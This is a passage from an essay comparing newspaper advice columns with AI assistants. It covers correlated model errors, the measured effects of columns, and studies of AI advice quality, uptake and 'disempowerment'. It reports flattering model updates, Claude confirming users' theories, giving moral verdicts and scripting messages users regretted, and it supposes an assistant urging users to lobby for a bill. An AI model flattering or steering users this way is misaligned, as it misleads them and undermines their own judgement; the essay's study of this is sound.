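Suppose every adviser has a 10% chance of having a particular blind spot, such as sending the wives of controlling husbands to couples counselling, and that an adviser who has it gives all such wives bad advice. If 200 columnists answer equal numbers of these wives, and their blind spots are independent, we should expect 20 columnists to give bad advice. If one model answers everybody, there is a 10% chance that every wife gets bad advice and a 90% chance that none does. The expected share of bad answers is 10% in both cases.

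The number of independent advisers affects how far the result may stray from that average. If *n* of them answer equal shares of the questions, the standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9 / *n*).

| Who answers | Expected share of bad answers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 200 independent columnists | 10% | 2 points |
| 4 independent models | 10% | 15 points |
| 2 independent columnists | 10% | 21 points |
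| 1 shared model | 10% | 30 points |

With 200 columnists, the chance that at least a fifth of them share the blind spot is less than one in 10,000. A second opinion is also more useful, because a wife who consults two of these columnists has a 1% chance of getting bad advice from both, while if she asks the same model twice, the chance is still 10%.

In 2021, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied a related problem, in which many decision-makers adopt the same scoring rule. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a shared rule can look best to each decision-maker even when society would be better off with a variety of less accurate judges. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which everyone uses one model and its errors are perfectly correlated.

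This calculation makes the columnists look better than they were, because it assumes their blind spots were independent. They read the same doctors, lived under the same laws and, in Britain, recommended the same few charities. If the correlation between any two of the 200 columnists were only 0.2, the standard deviation would be about 14 points instead of 2. Syndication had also concentrated advice long before AI did. If the sisters Landers and Phillips had each answered half the country, the standard deviation would have been 21 points even if they had thought independently. They agreed on nearly everything, so it would have been higher.

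It is also too harsh on the models, since people use several of them and the models differ. How much this lowers the standard deviation depends on how evenly users are spread among them. If one assistant answered 80% of the questions and two independent rivals answered 10% each, the standard deviation would be 24 points, not far below that of a single model. Habits that the companies' models share, such as the comforting tone, would raise it.

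Concentration does make mistakes easier to correct. Removing a blind spot from 200 columnists means persuading each one, and Landers alone took years to change her mind about homosexuality. A company can change the advice in millions of conversations by updating one model, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it withdrew a flattering update within days. But an update can introduce a new fault just as quickly, and the company has to recognize a habit as a fault before it will correct it. A user who needed permission to leave and got only sympathy is unlikely to complain. A company that regards withholding that permission as good manners, or as protection from lawsuits, has little reason to look for users like her.

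## What did advice columns do to their readers?

Columnists rarely found out whether anyone acted on their advice, because few letter-writers wrote back. The strongest evidence of readers acting on advice concerns health and politics rather than love, because requests for pamphlets and letters to senators can be counted.

### Pamphlets, senators and Alzheimer's disease

Sometime before the spring of 1971, Ann Landers suggested in her column that women examine their own breasts for cancer. Readers then asked the American Cancer Society for 250,000 copies of a pamphlet. Mary Lasker, a campaigner for medical research, gives that figure in her oral history, *Mary Lasker* (Columbia University Libraries, 2006). She was the society's honorary chairman and presumably got the number from its staff.

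Lasker was campaigning for a Senate bill to set up a national cancer authority outside the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. She feared the bill would never get out of committee, so she telephoned Landers, whom she had met once. Landers read the bill and devoted a column to it in April 1971. By Lasker's account, the column "certainly delivered" between 500,000 and a million letters to the Senate.

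According to Lasker, Alan Cranston of California and Gaylord Nelson of Wisconsin each reported 60,000 letters, and Charles Percy and Adlai Stevenson of Illinois reported 28,000 and 20,000, for a total of 168,000. The other 96 senators would have needed about 3,500 letters each to reach her lower estimate, which is believable. They would have needed about 8,700 each to reach the higher one, which is less believable. Wisconsin had under a quarter of California's population, so either its newspapers gave the column unusual prominence or Lasker misremembered Nelson's number.

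The number of letters also probably overstates the number of people who wrote. Every reader had two senators, and many probably wrote to both, so 500,000 letters could have come from as few as 250,000 readers. In a letter to the health secretary, Elliot Richardson, Landers (1971) put her daily readership at 54 million. If she was right, even a million letters from a million different people would have come from fewer than 2% of her readers. That was a lot of mail by the Senate's standards, but it doesn't show how the column affected the rest of her readers.

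Lasker had reasons to be generous to Landers. The two women later lobbied Congress together, according to Columbia University Libraries' transcript, and a photograph at Michigan Public (2021) shows Lasker presenting Landers with the award named after Lasker's husband. But Lasker could compare the column with another appeal for letters. According to the same transcript, a doctor on her citizens' committee had alerted cancer societies around the country, and she thought it would be remarkable if he had produced a few hundred letters per senator.

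The column's effect on the law is harder to establish. Columbia University Libraries reports that when the bill reached the House, Lasker's side bought newspaper advertisements in selected districts. The advertisements quoted Landers and asked people to telephone or wire their representatives, so the later pressure came partly from paid advertising. President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act on 23 December 1971. The National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars* describes it as a compromise, reached after officials and scientists had fought Lasker's plan to take cancer research out of the NIH. The letters probably got the bill moving, but Lasker did not get everything she wanted.

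Landers's readers also heard mainly one side. Richardson wrote to her, and she asked her editors about printing his letter, but they objected that this would turn the column into a political forum. She told him she had wanted to give her readers an "opportunity to express themselves", though most of them were expressing an opinion they had just got from her.

Dear Abby's best-documented success came nine years later. On 23 October 1980 Pauline Phillips printed a letter from "Desperate in N.Y.", whose husband had Alzheimer's, a disease few Americans had heard of at the time. Phillips began her reply "You are not alone" and referred her to a newly formed charity, the Alzheimer's Association. Lonnie Wollin, a founder who was running the charity's headquarters from his law office, said more than 22,000 pieces of mail asking for information arrived within two weeks.

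Wollin saw the mail himself, but he published this account in January 2013, in a tribute written around the time Phillips's death was announced. He gives the husband's age as 60, although the man's wife wrote that he fell ill at 50, so the mail count may not be exact either. The charity also benefits from the story. Phillips's daughter Jeanne appeared in its advertising (Alzheimer's Association, 2003) and told her mother's story in a fundraising letter, *Alzheimer's Champions run in the family*. Still, Wollin is unlikely to be wrong that an enormous amount of mail suddenly filled his office.

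In the pamphlet and Alzheimer's cases, the column almost certainly prompted the letters, since little else would make so many strangers write to the same small address, or ask for the same leaflet, at once. But asking for a leaflet is a small step, and nobody counted how many women went on to examine their breasts. Some requests could also have been bulk orders, with a clinic or women's club asking for hundreds of copies.

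### What readers said about the advice

In 1984 Landers marked 29 years as a columnist by printing eight letters from people she had helped. In *Ann's had impact*, she explains that she had asked readers who had benefited from her advice to tell her how. She did not ask to hear from anyone whose marriage her advice had made worse, and she chose which letters to print.

Six of the eight were mainly about health. A woman in Beaumont, Texas, had read the warning signs of cancer in the column eleven years earlier, gone to a doctor and had a breast removed within 48 hours. A man in Omaha had quit smoking three packs a day. His brother had not quit and had died in 1980, so the man felt certain Landers had saved him from lung cancer. He could not know that, since many heavy smokers never get the disease. The Beaumont woman's account is stronger evidence because she remembered what she read, what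 she did next and how soon.

The other two letters were about marriage. Landers had told both wives to ask themselves whether life would be better with their husband or without him. One, in Chicago, decided she would be better off without a man who abused her and cheated, and threw him out. The other, in Portland, Oregon, had discovered that her husband was a transvestite. She added up his good points, stayed with him and came to enjoy their evenings with wigs and chiffon. The same question led the women to opposite decisions, and each was glad of hers. But Landers is unlikely to have printed a letter from a wife who had asked herself the question, left and regretted it.

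The sociologist Dawn Currie held interviews and focus groups with 48 girls aged 13 to 17 about the magazines they read. Angela McRobbie had admitted in her study of *Jackie* that nobody knew how girls actually read such magazines, and Currie's work partly answered that question. According to the publisher's summary of Currie's book, *Girl Talk*, the girls preferred written items to the glossy photographs that earlier researchers had assumed were the attraction. They liked advice columns best because they found them useful in everyday life, especially at school.

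Currie thought magazines encouraged girls to doubt themselves instead of questioning what their culture expected of girls, and that school life reinforced the message. In a 2001 article in *Feminist Theory*, she examined how advice pages shape a girl's efforts to become an individual, which she regards as a task that a particular culture sets its teenagers. A girl could find a column useful because it told her how to meet expectations she had never thought to question, and this was what worried Currie. But the 48 interviews cannot show that the magazines caused the self-doubt. That would require a comparison with similar girls who did not read them, since anxious girls may have been keener on advice in the first place.

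Lovegrove reached a similar conclusion from letters in British girls' magazines and a survey of adults who had read such magazines in their teens. Some girls argued with what they read, but she found that the magazines' patriarchal influence stayed with them as adults. Her evidence covers a longer period than Currie's but depends on memory. Adults may find it hard to separate what they learned from a magazine like Just Seventeen from what they learned from their mothers.

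### Reading other people's problems

Most readers never wrote to a column, so any good that columns did them came mostly through other people's letters. The clearest evidence comes from Ireland. *‘Please help me, I am so miserable!’* (Kelly, 2022) examines two problem pages that the youth group of the Irish Family Planning Association ran in the late 1980s, one in Fresh, a magazine for younger teenagers, and one in the music magazine Hot Press. Irish schools did not have to teach sex education until 1997, and sex between men was a crime until 1993. The association kept 114 of the original letters, so Kelly could read what young people had written before it was edited.

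Some letter writers were thinking about other readers. A 15-year-old who was worried about having sex with her boyfriend asked the magazine to print her letter for anyone with the same problem who was "afraid to write in". A 17-year-old boy with incontinence asked for the same thing in case it helped somebody else. The youth group replied to every letter by post, so they did not need to appear in print to get an answer. Lovegrove reports that in Britain in the 1980s, a reader of Just Seventeen hoped the magazine would print her story so that others would realise "how stupid it is to behave like this".

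The Irish letters also include one from a reader who had been helped. Paul, in his mid-thirties, thanked Hot Press for printing a woman's letter describing a mental block about sex. He had recognised himself in it, "even though I am a man", and was now writing about his own sexual problem. Her letter had helped him put the problem into words and had evidently given him some courage to write.

Advice columns could show readers that they were not alone, which is a more specific benefit than sympathy. In 1989, a boy of 18 who dressed in women's clothes wrote that he didn't know if there were many others like him. The youth group told him that there were, and gave him the number of a support group. Any reader with the same secret got the same answer without having to tell anyone. A gay man in his early twenties had broken off a friendship to avoid admitting that he was in love. He was lonely,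 but he was also addressing other readers when he wrote that some of them might be going through the same thing.

A printed answer could also correct a mistake that many readers shared. Peter, 18, suspected that a workmate was gay, feared catching AIDS from him and asked whether to warn the others. The columnist told him that he could not catch it from everyday contact and that the workmate's sexuality was none of his business. A private reply would have protected only that workmate from gossip, but the printed one may also have protected people whose workmates were thinking of spreading similar warnings.

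Some readers gained perspective from problems they did not share. A writer in The Daily Astorian (2022) remembers being appalled, as a girl in Oregon, by a dish a woman described to Dear Abby, and then realising how lucky she was that her own family wasn't in that position. The novelist Steve Almond, who co-wrote the column Dear Sugar, told the Columbia Journalism Review that people feel forbidden to admit doubt in public. Reading letters from strangers who don't know what to do is a relief from that. Readers also enjoyed the letters as gossip, so they were likely to read about a problem before they had it.

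The letters could comfort readers even when some were invented. Jon O'Brien, who wrote most of the Irish answers, sometimes made up a letter from calls to the group's telephone line, so that the page would cover a common worry nobody had written about. He also invented "Jody Wilson", his agony aunt at Fresh, and used a photograph of his girlfriend for her. In March 1989 the magazine replaced Jody with O'Brien under his own name, and the group noticed no change in the number or sex of the letter-writers, which suggests that these teenagers cared more about getting an answer they could trust than about who Jody was.

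But readers could learn they were not alone only if an editor printed a problem like theirs. The girl in Oregon and her friend Janet had both developed early and could not talk to their mothers about it. They had never seen the subject in Dear Abby, so they wrote in as "Growing Girls in Oregon", but begged Phillips not to print the letter in case somebody traced it to them. If every girl in their position had asked the same, none of them would have seen such a letter in the column.

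### Why 100,000 letters are not an opinion poll

Knowing that somebody shares your problem does not tell you how common it is, so columnists tried to find out by polling their readers. Castro reports that when Phillips asked whether women over fifty enjoy sex, half of the 227,000 people who replied were enthusiastic. Landers's best-known poll began with a letter from a man who wanted a penile implant. A woman responded that 98 women in 100 would prefer tenderness to intercourse, so Landers asked her female readers which they preferred.

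More than 100,000 people replied within three weeks and 72% said yes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Surprised Columnist Gets 100,000 Replies*, though the Associated Press' *Ann Landers dead at 83* puts the total at about 90,000. A random sample of that size would have been accurate to within about 0.3 percentage points, but these women chose to write in, and a large number of replies doesn't correct for that.

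The problem is self-selection, because people decide whether to answer, and those with one opinion may be much keener to do so. Landers's 1975 poll, which asked parents whether they would have children if they could live their lives over again, is the textbook case because other people later asked the same question. Econlib (2008) collects most of the results, drawing on a lecture by the statistician David Bellhouse. Lane, in *Childless and happy*, repeated the question for her own advice column in 2018.

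| Who asked | How people came to answer | Would have children again |
|---|---|---|
| Ann Landers, 1975 | readers wrote in | 30% |
| Good Housekeeping | readers wrote in | 95% |
| Kansas City Star | random sample of residents | 94% |
| Newsday, 1976 | national random sample | 91% |
| Annie Lane, 2018 | readers wrote in | 77% |

The two random samples gave nearly the same result, while the results of the three volunteer polls differ by up to 65 points. Lane's figure is not quite comparable, because some of the people who wrote to her may never have had children.

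A result like Landers's can occur even if few regretful parents write in, as long as other parents do so much less often. *Parents and Buyer's Remorse*, which tracked down the original Newsday article, notes that 93% of the people who answered this question said yes, which leaves 7% with regrets. Suppose a million parents read Landers's question, of whom 70,000 had regrets and 930,000 did not. If one in ten of the regretful parents wrote in, she would get 7,000 letters from them. If one in 310 of the others did, she would get 3,000. Regretful parents would then account for 70% of her mail, which matches the actual result. In general, if a share *p* of readers hold an opinion and write in at rate *a*, while everyone else writes at rate *b*, the opinion's share of the mail is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). The columnist sees only that share and cannot calculate *p* from it without knowing the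 two rates.

Landers understood some of this. She wrote that "the hurt, angry and disenchanted" write more readily than contented people, but also that people told her things they would not dare tell anyone else. The second explanation may be partly right, since a parent may not admit regret to an interviewer. But Good Housekeeping's readers also wrote in, and 95% of them said yes, so the privacy of a letter cannot by itself explain Landers's result. Contented parents who had seen her result may have been eager to contradict her.

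The tenderness poll's second fault was its wording. *Can 72,3000 Wives All Be Wrong?* (Barlow, 1985) reports that Landers asked women whether an embrace and some tenderness would satisfy them without sex. A woman could say yes and still prefer to have both. Yet *Advise and Conquer*, a 1996 Los Angeles Times profile, credited Landers's surveys with telling America that most women prefer cuddling. Landers was also astonished that 40% of the women who said yes were under 40. That would be surprising only if far fewer than 40% of all respondents were under 40, and the reports do not give that figure.

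The number of letters mainly measures how much people want to write. Landers told Time that 15,000 people responded when she asked which way to hang toilet paper, about 50% more than had told her whether they would have children if they could choose again. Her polls may still have affected readers, and not always for the better. The 1975 result could comfort a mother who sometimes wished she had stayed childless, but it could also lead a young couple to believe, falsely, that most parents regret having children.

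### Did anyone check whether the advice worked?

Historians have studied the letters sent to advice columns and sociologists have studied the readers, but no published study appears to have followed the letter-writers to find out whether they took the advice or whether their relationships improved. In a radio survey by Serres and colleagues, some listeners said a call-in programme had led them to seek counselling. This is closer to such a follow-up than any research on newspapers, but the survey did not cover whether the counselling helped.

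The nearest thing to a follow-up is a 2004 Salon column, *Since you asked*, in which Cary Tennis asked people he had advised that year how they were doing and printed ten of their stories. One woman had followed his advice "to the letter" and chosen one of two men. He turned out to have cancer, and she was still happy with her choice. A mother who feared that her husband was careless about their son's peanut allergy had ignored Tennis's suggestion of a therapist and set strict rules instead, and there had been no more close calls. Both outcomes were good, though only one of the women took his advice, so even a good outcome is weak evidence about the advice.

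Three of the ten had shown the man concerned their letter or the answer, or said that he had read it. A new wife asked her husband to answer her letter as if he were Tennis, and his reply, a parody full of percentages, got them talking. Another woman said that seeing her words "on a public forum" had helped her husband, and the family was leaving Los Angeles for an old tulip farm. The letter may have helped these couples more than the answer.

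Sceptics think most people ignore advice. Robb (2016), in *Advice columns are thriving*, cites experiments by the psychologist Ilan Yaniv. He asked students to estimate the dates of historical events, then showed them someone else's estimate and let them revise their own. They moved only slightly towards the other person's answer. In another study, people were more likely to ignore an opinion the further it was from their own. Robb concludes that relationship advice may be the most useless kind of advice.

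Advice did make Yaniv's students more accurate, even though they gave it less weight than it deserved. They were also estimating historical dates, whereas someone asking about her own marriage knows far more about it than the adviser does. Still, the experiments are a reason to doubt Marjorie Proops's belief that people would probably do what she told them. A columnist in Psyche's *Adventures of an agony uncle* thinks that he mostly gives people permission for something they were already about to do. If he is right, a letter-writer may follow his advice exactly even though it didn't change her decision, but it might have spared her some months of hesitation.

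Readers' satisfaction is no better as a measure of what the advice did. A boy named Martin wrote to Fresh because one of his testicles was smaller than the other, and was told not to worry and to see a doctor. He wrote back that the advice had put his mind at rest. He had never had the courage to go to a doctor, and Kelly does not report that he went.

A columnist who answered letters privately could have tested the effects of her advice. After setting aside the urgent letters, she could have picked half of the rest at random to answer at once, and answered the others a month later. Just before sending the second batch of replies, she could have asked everyone how things stood. Any difference between the groups would have been due to the advice, or at least to getting a reply. The test would still have missed the effects on people who hadn't written in, such as a letter writer's husband,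 unless she asked them too.

### What depended on print

Martin and the Growing Girls in Oregon would have got much the same help from a private chat, and the Growing Girls would not have had to fear that their neighbours would recognise them. Privacy would also have spared the mother of the boy with the peanut allergy. Readers attacked her family so savagely on Salon's forum that she never went back, and she said the wounds still hurt. Publishing letters benefited other readers but exposed the people who wrote them to this kind of treatment.

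The woman in Beaumont hated medical examinations and had avoided them for four years. She came across the warning signs of cancer because they were in a column she read anyway. She could not have learned them from a private chat, because she had not asked a question. An assistant's answer to someone else's question about cancer does nothing for a woman like her, however good it is. Similarly, a wife who begins to wonder about her own husband only after reading about another woman's controlling one would not be helped by an answer given to that woman in private.

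The letters to the Senate also depended on print because readers across the country saw the same appeal at about the same time, so their letters arrived together and senators noticed. An AI company could produce a similar surge of letters by having its assistant urge millions of users to support a bill. But Richardson could read what Landers had told her readers and write to her about it, while he could not have seen what an assistant was telling people in private.

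An assistant can tell a lonely 18-year-old that many other people are like him, and it will usually be right. But he has to take its word for it, while a reader of Hot Press could see a letter from someone in the same position. The 15-year-old who asked Fresh to print her letter also wanted to help a girl too frightened to write, which a private answer couldn't do.

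## Is advice from machines good, and what does it do to people who take it?

Nobody appears to have checked whether advice columns helped the people who wrote to them. Researchers have begun to run trials of whether advice from AI assistants helps people, but more often they have asked people whether a machine's answer looks good, which is quicker.

### Assistants against columnists

In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) found that most people preferred ChatGPT's answers to columnists' for balance, completeness, empathy, helpfulness and overall quality. They took five questions at random from each of ten columns, including Dear Abby, Dear Prudence and Miss Manners, and put them to ChatGPT, using the GPT-4 model. Each of 404 people recruited online then read one question with both answers, unlabelled, and chose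 between them on each measure.

ChatGPT's answers had averaged 281 words, about twice the columnists' 142, so the researchers repeated the survey with 401 other people and told ChatGPT to keep to the columnist's length. ChatGPT again did better on all five measures. The published test statistics imply that the share of people who picked its answer this time ranged from 69% for empathy to 77% for completeness.

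Yet when the researchers asked the raters who should answer a problem of their own, 77% in the first survey and 85% in the second wanted a human. Many did not know that they had just preferred the machine's answer, because they could not tell which answer a computer had written and nobody told them. Howe and colleagues suspect that some would have been more willing to use the machine had they known. The surveys also measured only preference, not what people would do if the human took three weeks to reply or never did.

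*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of one eminent columnist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist for the New York Times. Americans rated the model's advice "slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful, and correct". According to The Decoder, 900 people judged answers to 50 dilemmas, and their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly between the two. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such results should be treated with some skepticism because the column's questions are so hard. If thoughtful people disagree about a dilemma, a high score for correctness mostly shows that the raters agreed with the answer.

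Licensed mental health clinicians reached a similar verdict in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025), where they compared GPT-4's advice with answers that experts had given readers in a Swedish national newspaper. They judged GPT-4's advice comparable or better and could not tell the two apart. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* (2026) describes work by Vowels on relationship advice, in which participants found ChatGPT more helpful and more empathetic than relationship experts.

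Forum users do no better than columnists. For *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 161 people who give advice at work, including teachers, personnel staff, careers coaches, therapists and personal trainers. The researchers call them experts but concede that they may not strictly be. Each participant read two posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum about self-discipline, with four unlabelled answers to each: the top-voted comment, another popular comment, and replies by GPT-4o and GPT-5.

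The raters scored each answer on six scales, such as effectiveness, clarity and respect, and then ranked the four answers. Both models beat the top-voted comment, and their lead grew when the raters imagined the person following the advice for several months. GPT-4o did slightly better than the newer GPT-5 on almost every scale, so a model that is better at mathematics or coding does not necessarily seem a better adviser. None of the advice concerned a marriage, however, and the raters only imagined its effects over those months.

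Knowing or guessing who wrote an answer also changes how people rate it. In one experiment in *Me vs. the machine?* (2025), people rated ChatGPT's advice more highly than human advice only when they didn't know ChatGPT had written it. The Swedish newspaper's clinicians gave better marks to answers they believed an expert had written, whoever the real author was. But the raters of the Reddit posts flagged the models' answers as machine-written much more often than the human ones and still ranked them higher, so suspecting that a machine wrote an answer doesn't always put people off.

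### Why a good rating is not a good outcome

All these raters were judging a piece of writing, without knowing the letter-writer's husband or having to live with the consequences of the advice. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) applies the term "credence good", which economists use for something whose quality the buyer cannot observe directly. People who cannot tell whether advice is sound go by its fluency and confident tone, and language models are good at both.

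A second experiment by Kumar, Zhang and colleagues suggests how much presentation affects ratings. They had a model revise top-voted Reddit comments in two ways. In one, the model looked for gaps and filled them, and the average comment grew from 113 words to 317. In the other, it followed suggestions from raters in the first experiment, and the comments stayed at about 120 words. A new group of 49 raters put the long versions first overall and the short ones last, even though the short ones included changes that the earlier raters had asked for.

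Length cannot be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT also beat the columnists when the answers were equally long. Style may explain some of the rest. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues this about an earlier survey, in which people compared GPT-4's explanations of right and wrong with those of university students.

The measures can also favor the wrong answer. Ann Landers told "Desperate in Des Moines", whose husband was planning to sell the house, to see a lawyer immediately. An assistant might instead acknowledge her distress, consider why her husband could be worried about money and set out five options. Its answer would probably score higher for balance, completeness and empathy, but she might lose the house while she thought about the options. Raters would notice this only if some of them knew how risky a delay could be.

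People in the quarrel are not reliable judges of the advice either, since they rate flattering answers more highly even though those answers leave them less willing to make peace. To find out whether advice helps, researchers have to follow up with people after they have had time to act on it.

### What happened after twenty minutes of advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) did follow up with participants. Most of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They recruited a representative sample of 2,302 British adults. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a subject, answered questions about their life and talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight randomly chosen groups discussed problems in their chosen subject, and the model had different instructions for each group. A ninth group talked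 to it about hobbies and interests, as a comparison. About 95% of the participants answered further questions two to three weeks later.

By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal subject said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. In a separate breakdown by subject, the figures were 73.0% for health, 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers. All three are below 75.6%, evidently because the researchers sorted these conversations by what people had talked about. People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% followed the advice.

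These rates look high beside those in Ilan Yaniv's experiments, where students barely moved their estimates towards somebody else's. But participants reported their own behaviour, and a woman who had always meant to ring her sister could say that she followed GPT-4o's advice to do so. The hobby group gives some idea of how readily people say yes to such a question. The 16-point gap between the groups is therefore more informative than the 75.6%, though it too depends on what people remembered and were willing to admit. Participants followed advice they found surprising more often than advice they had expected, which is some evidence against the idea that they only did what they had already planned.

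The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression, sleep, life satisfaction and other factors into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower, relative to their starting scores, than those who had talked about hobbies. At the follow-up the difference was 0.02, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, so the advice had no detectable lasting effect. Because averages can hide harm to a few people, the researchers also counted those whose symptoms of depression or anxiety had become markedly worse. The share was roughly 6% to 8% in every group, including the hobbies group.

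People who followed the advice felt better afterwards than people who did not, but the difference was at least as large in the hobby group, so the advice itself may not be the reason. Perhaps acting on any suggestion cheers people up, or perhaps people who are already ready to change something both follow advice and feel better.

The trial does not show whether the advice was worth having. Everyone in it talked to a machine, so Luettgau and colleagues can compare advice with a pleasant chat, but not with talking to a friend or counsellor, or spending an evening alone. The participants had also signed up for a paid study and picked a subject, whereas many people who consult an assistant at three in the morning are desperate. A single conversation was unlikely to change a general score much for someone who was not in serious trouble.

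Well-being after three weeks is also a doubtful test of relationship advice. A wife who rightly leaves a controlling husband may be frightened and short of money by then. A husband may feel fine after a chatbot persuades him that a quarrel was all his wife's fault. The researchers also did not ask participants' partners how they were doing.

The trial also does not show that GPT-4o was safe to consult without a filter. A second model checked every message before the participant saw it, and the system replaced any that it flagged as harmful. The researchers later reviewed the flagged messages and concluded that, without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 people (under 1%) would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply in a single short conversation. Someone who consults an assistant every week for a year has many more chances to see one.

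### Five days with an assistant that remembers

In some of the groups, the model had the participant's questionnaire answers. This raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Those participants also scored slightly higher on well-being at the follow-up than people whose model had no information about them, though no higher than the hobby group. Assistants now keep notes on their users, and the worry is that this will lead people to trust them more than they should.

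In *Tailored to you*, published in September 2026, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind, on relationships alone. They had 992 people talk to a model for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. Each day had a set topic, such as what people valued in a relationship, how they showed affection or where their boundaries lay. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the model. One started afresh each day, one received summaries of the earlier conversations, and one received a profile based on a long questionnaire the participant had filled in beforehand.

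Participants' feeling of closeness to the model rose by about 0.15 points a day, starting near the middle of the scale. They also came to see the model as more competent and useful, and said their conversations were growing more intimate. Closeness grew equally in all three groups, so it made no measurable difference whether the model remembered anything.

Personalisation at first made people less willing to take advice. After the first session, both personalised groups reported taking less of it than the group whose model had no information about them, by 0.34 points with memory and 0.39 with the profile. The models in both personalised groups had instructions to tailor their replies, which may have put people off. The researchers suggest that people may find it presumptuous when a new acquaintance seems to know them, but that can hardly explain the result in the memory group, whose model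 had no memories on the first day.

Willingness to take advice then rose in every group. It rose faster in the group with profiles, where the gap had shrunk by about half by the fifth day. Repetition seems to have the same effect with ethical advice. Researchers at the Wharton business school found that people trusted an AI's guidance more as they saw more of it, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

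Memory did affect what people told the model. The number of personal details in their messages rose in all three groups, but it rose faster in the group whose model remembered. People in that group did not describe their conversations as more intimate than the others did, so they may have been sharing more than they realised. No group reported more regret than another about what they had shared.

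The most worrying result is that, after five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Comfort with asking humans had also fallen since the start in the group without personalisation and the group with memory, though it held steady in the group with profiles. Akbulut and colleagues think a model that draws on a questionnaire may seem more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend, than one that recalls yesterday's conversation. But the group without personalisation, whose model remembered nothing, showed the same decline as the group with memory, which doesn't fit that explanation well. The difference between the profile group and the group without personalisation in comfort with asking friends was also not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

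Everyone in this study used a chatbot too, so the study can't show how much of the change came from the conversations. Some of it may have come from answering the same questions about chatbots and friends twice in a week. The participants were also willing to talk to a machine about their relationships for five days, and 108 of the 1,107 who completed the first session did not complete all five. And people who say they feel less comfortable asking a friend for advice may still do it.

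### Letting the machine decide

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the best evidence on what people do when they seek advice of their own accord, rather than at researchers' request in a trial. It analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. They looked for conversations in which a user might come away with false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user believed beforehand or did next.

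A Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated each of the three risks in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The table gives Anthropic's reported rates of severe cases among conversations of every kind.

| What the user hands over | A typical case about a relationship | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement of the facts | Claude confirms the user's theory about what another person thinks or feels | 1 in 1,300 |
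| Moral judgement | Claude declares a partner "toxic" or says who was right | 1 in 2,100 |
| Decisions and actions | Claude writes the messages, and the user sends them word for word | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates were highest for conversations about relationships and lifestyle. About 8% of these had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind according to the paper's text, or about 9.5% according to a chart Anthropic published with its summary. The figure for software development was below 1%. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief or acted against their own values were much rarer, at about 0.6% of relationship and lifestyle conversations. This is probably an underestimate, because someone who regrets sending a message has no particular reason to go back and tell Claude.

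In the extreme cases, users consulted Claude at every step of a courtship. Over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, it wrote their exact words and emojis, estimated their chances of success, and gave instructions such as to wait three or four hours before replying. Others repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong or whether their partner loved them, and some ended relationships based on the answers. In about 50 conversations, users regretted messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write to lovers, former partners or relatives. Some said "It wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their own intuition.

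An agony aunt such as Angela Willans could tell a reader to finish with a man, but the reader had to find the words herself and could not write back in an hour to ask what to say next. Anthropic stresses that Claude's users asked for the verdicts and scripts and seldom objected to them, so making the model less flattering would not be enough to solve the problem. It could still give an honest verdict to someone who would have been better off deciding for herself.

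These figures depend on a particular idea of good advice. Sharma and colleagues hold that people have to discover their values for themselves, a view they connect with the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who wanted to help clients act on their own values. By that standard, much of what Willans and Landers printed had disempowerment potential. The researchers list "you must leave" among the examples of Claude prescribing decisions. That may be bad advice for a woman who is merely bored with her husband, but a woman whose husband times her trips to the shops and has taken her bank card may need to hear something very like it. The ratings are based on whether Claude made the judgement for the user, so the 8% includes an unknown number of people who got good advice.

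The finding also seems to conflict with van Nuenen's, that models' answers recommend leaving much less often than Reddit users' do. But van Nuenen gave each model a single post and took its first answer, while the users Sharma and colleagues describe kept asking, sometimes for 200 exchanges. In such conversations, the advice may start with having an open conversation and end with blocking the partner. The two studies also used different models.

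The reliability of the ratings is another weak point. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's on the four-level scale. This is a loose test, because a rater who marked everything "mild" would pass whenever the human chose "none", "mild" or "moderate". The broad contrast between relationships and software is too large for the method to explain, but the exact rates are less certain.

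The study has direct evidence that people can rate an answer highly even when it leads to a bad outcome. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average in conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval fell below average when there were signs that people had acted against their own values by following Claude's moral verdicts or using its scripts, but people who had adopted a false belief went on approving. So a company that trains its model on immediate approval may be rewarding some answers that people will come to regret, and waiting to see whether people regret an answer wouldn't help in the case of false beliefs.

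Among the conversations users submitted as feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why. People may have begun to trust Claude with more personal matters, or the kind of person who sends feedback may have changed.

### Whom would they have asked instead?

Whether any of this leaves people worse off depends on what they would have done without an assistant. Assistants may be taking the place of friends and professionals, or they may mostly reach people who had nobody to ask, as Marie Manning believed her column did in 1898.

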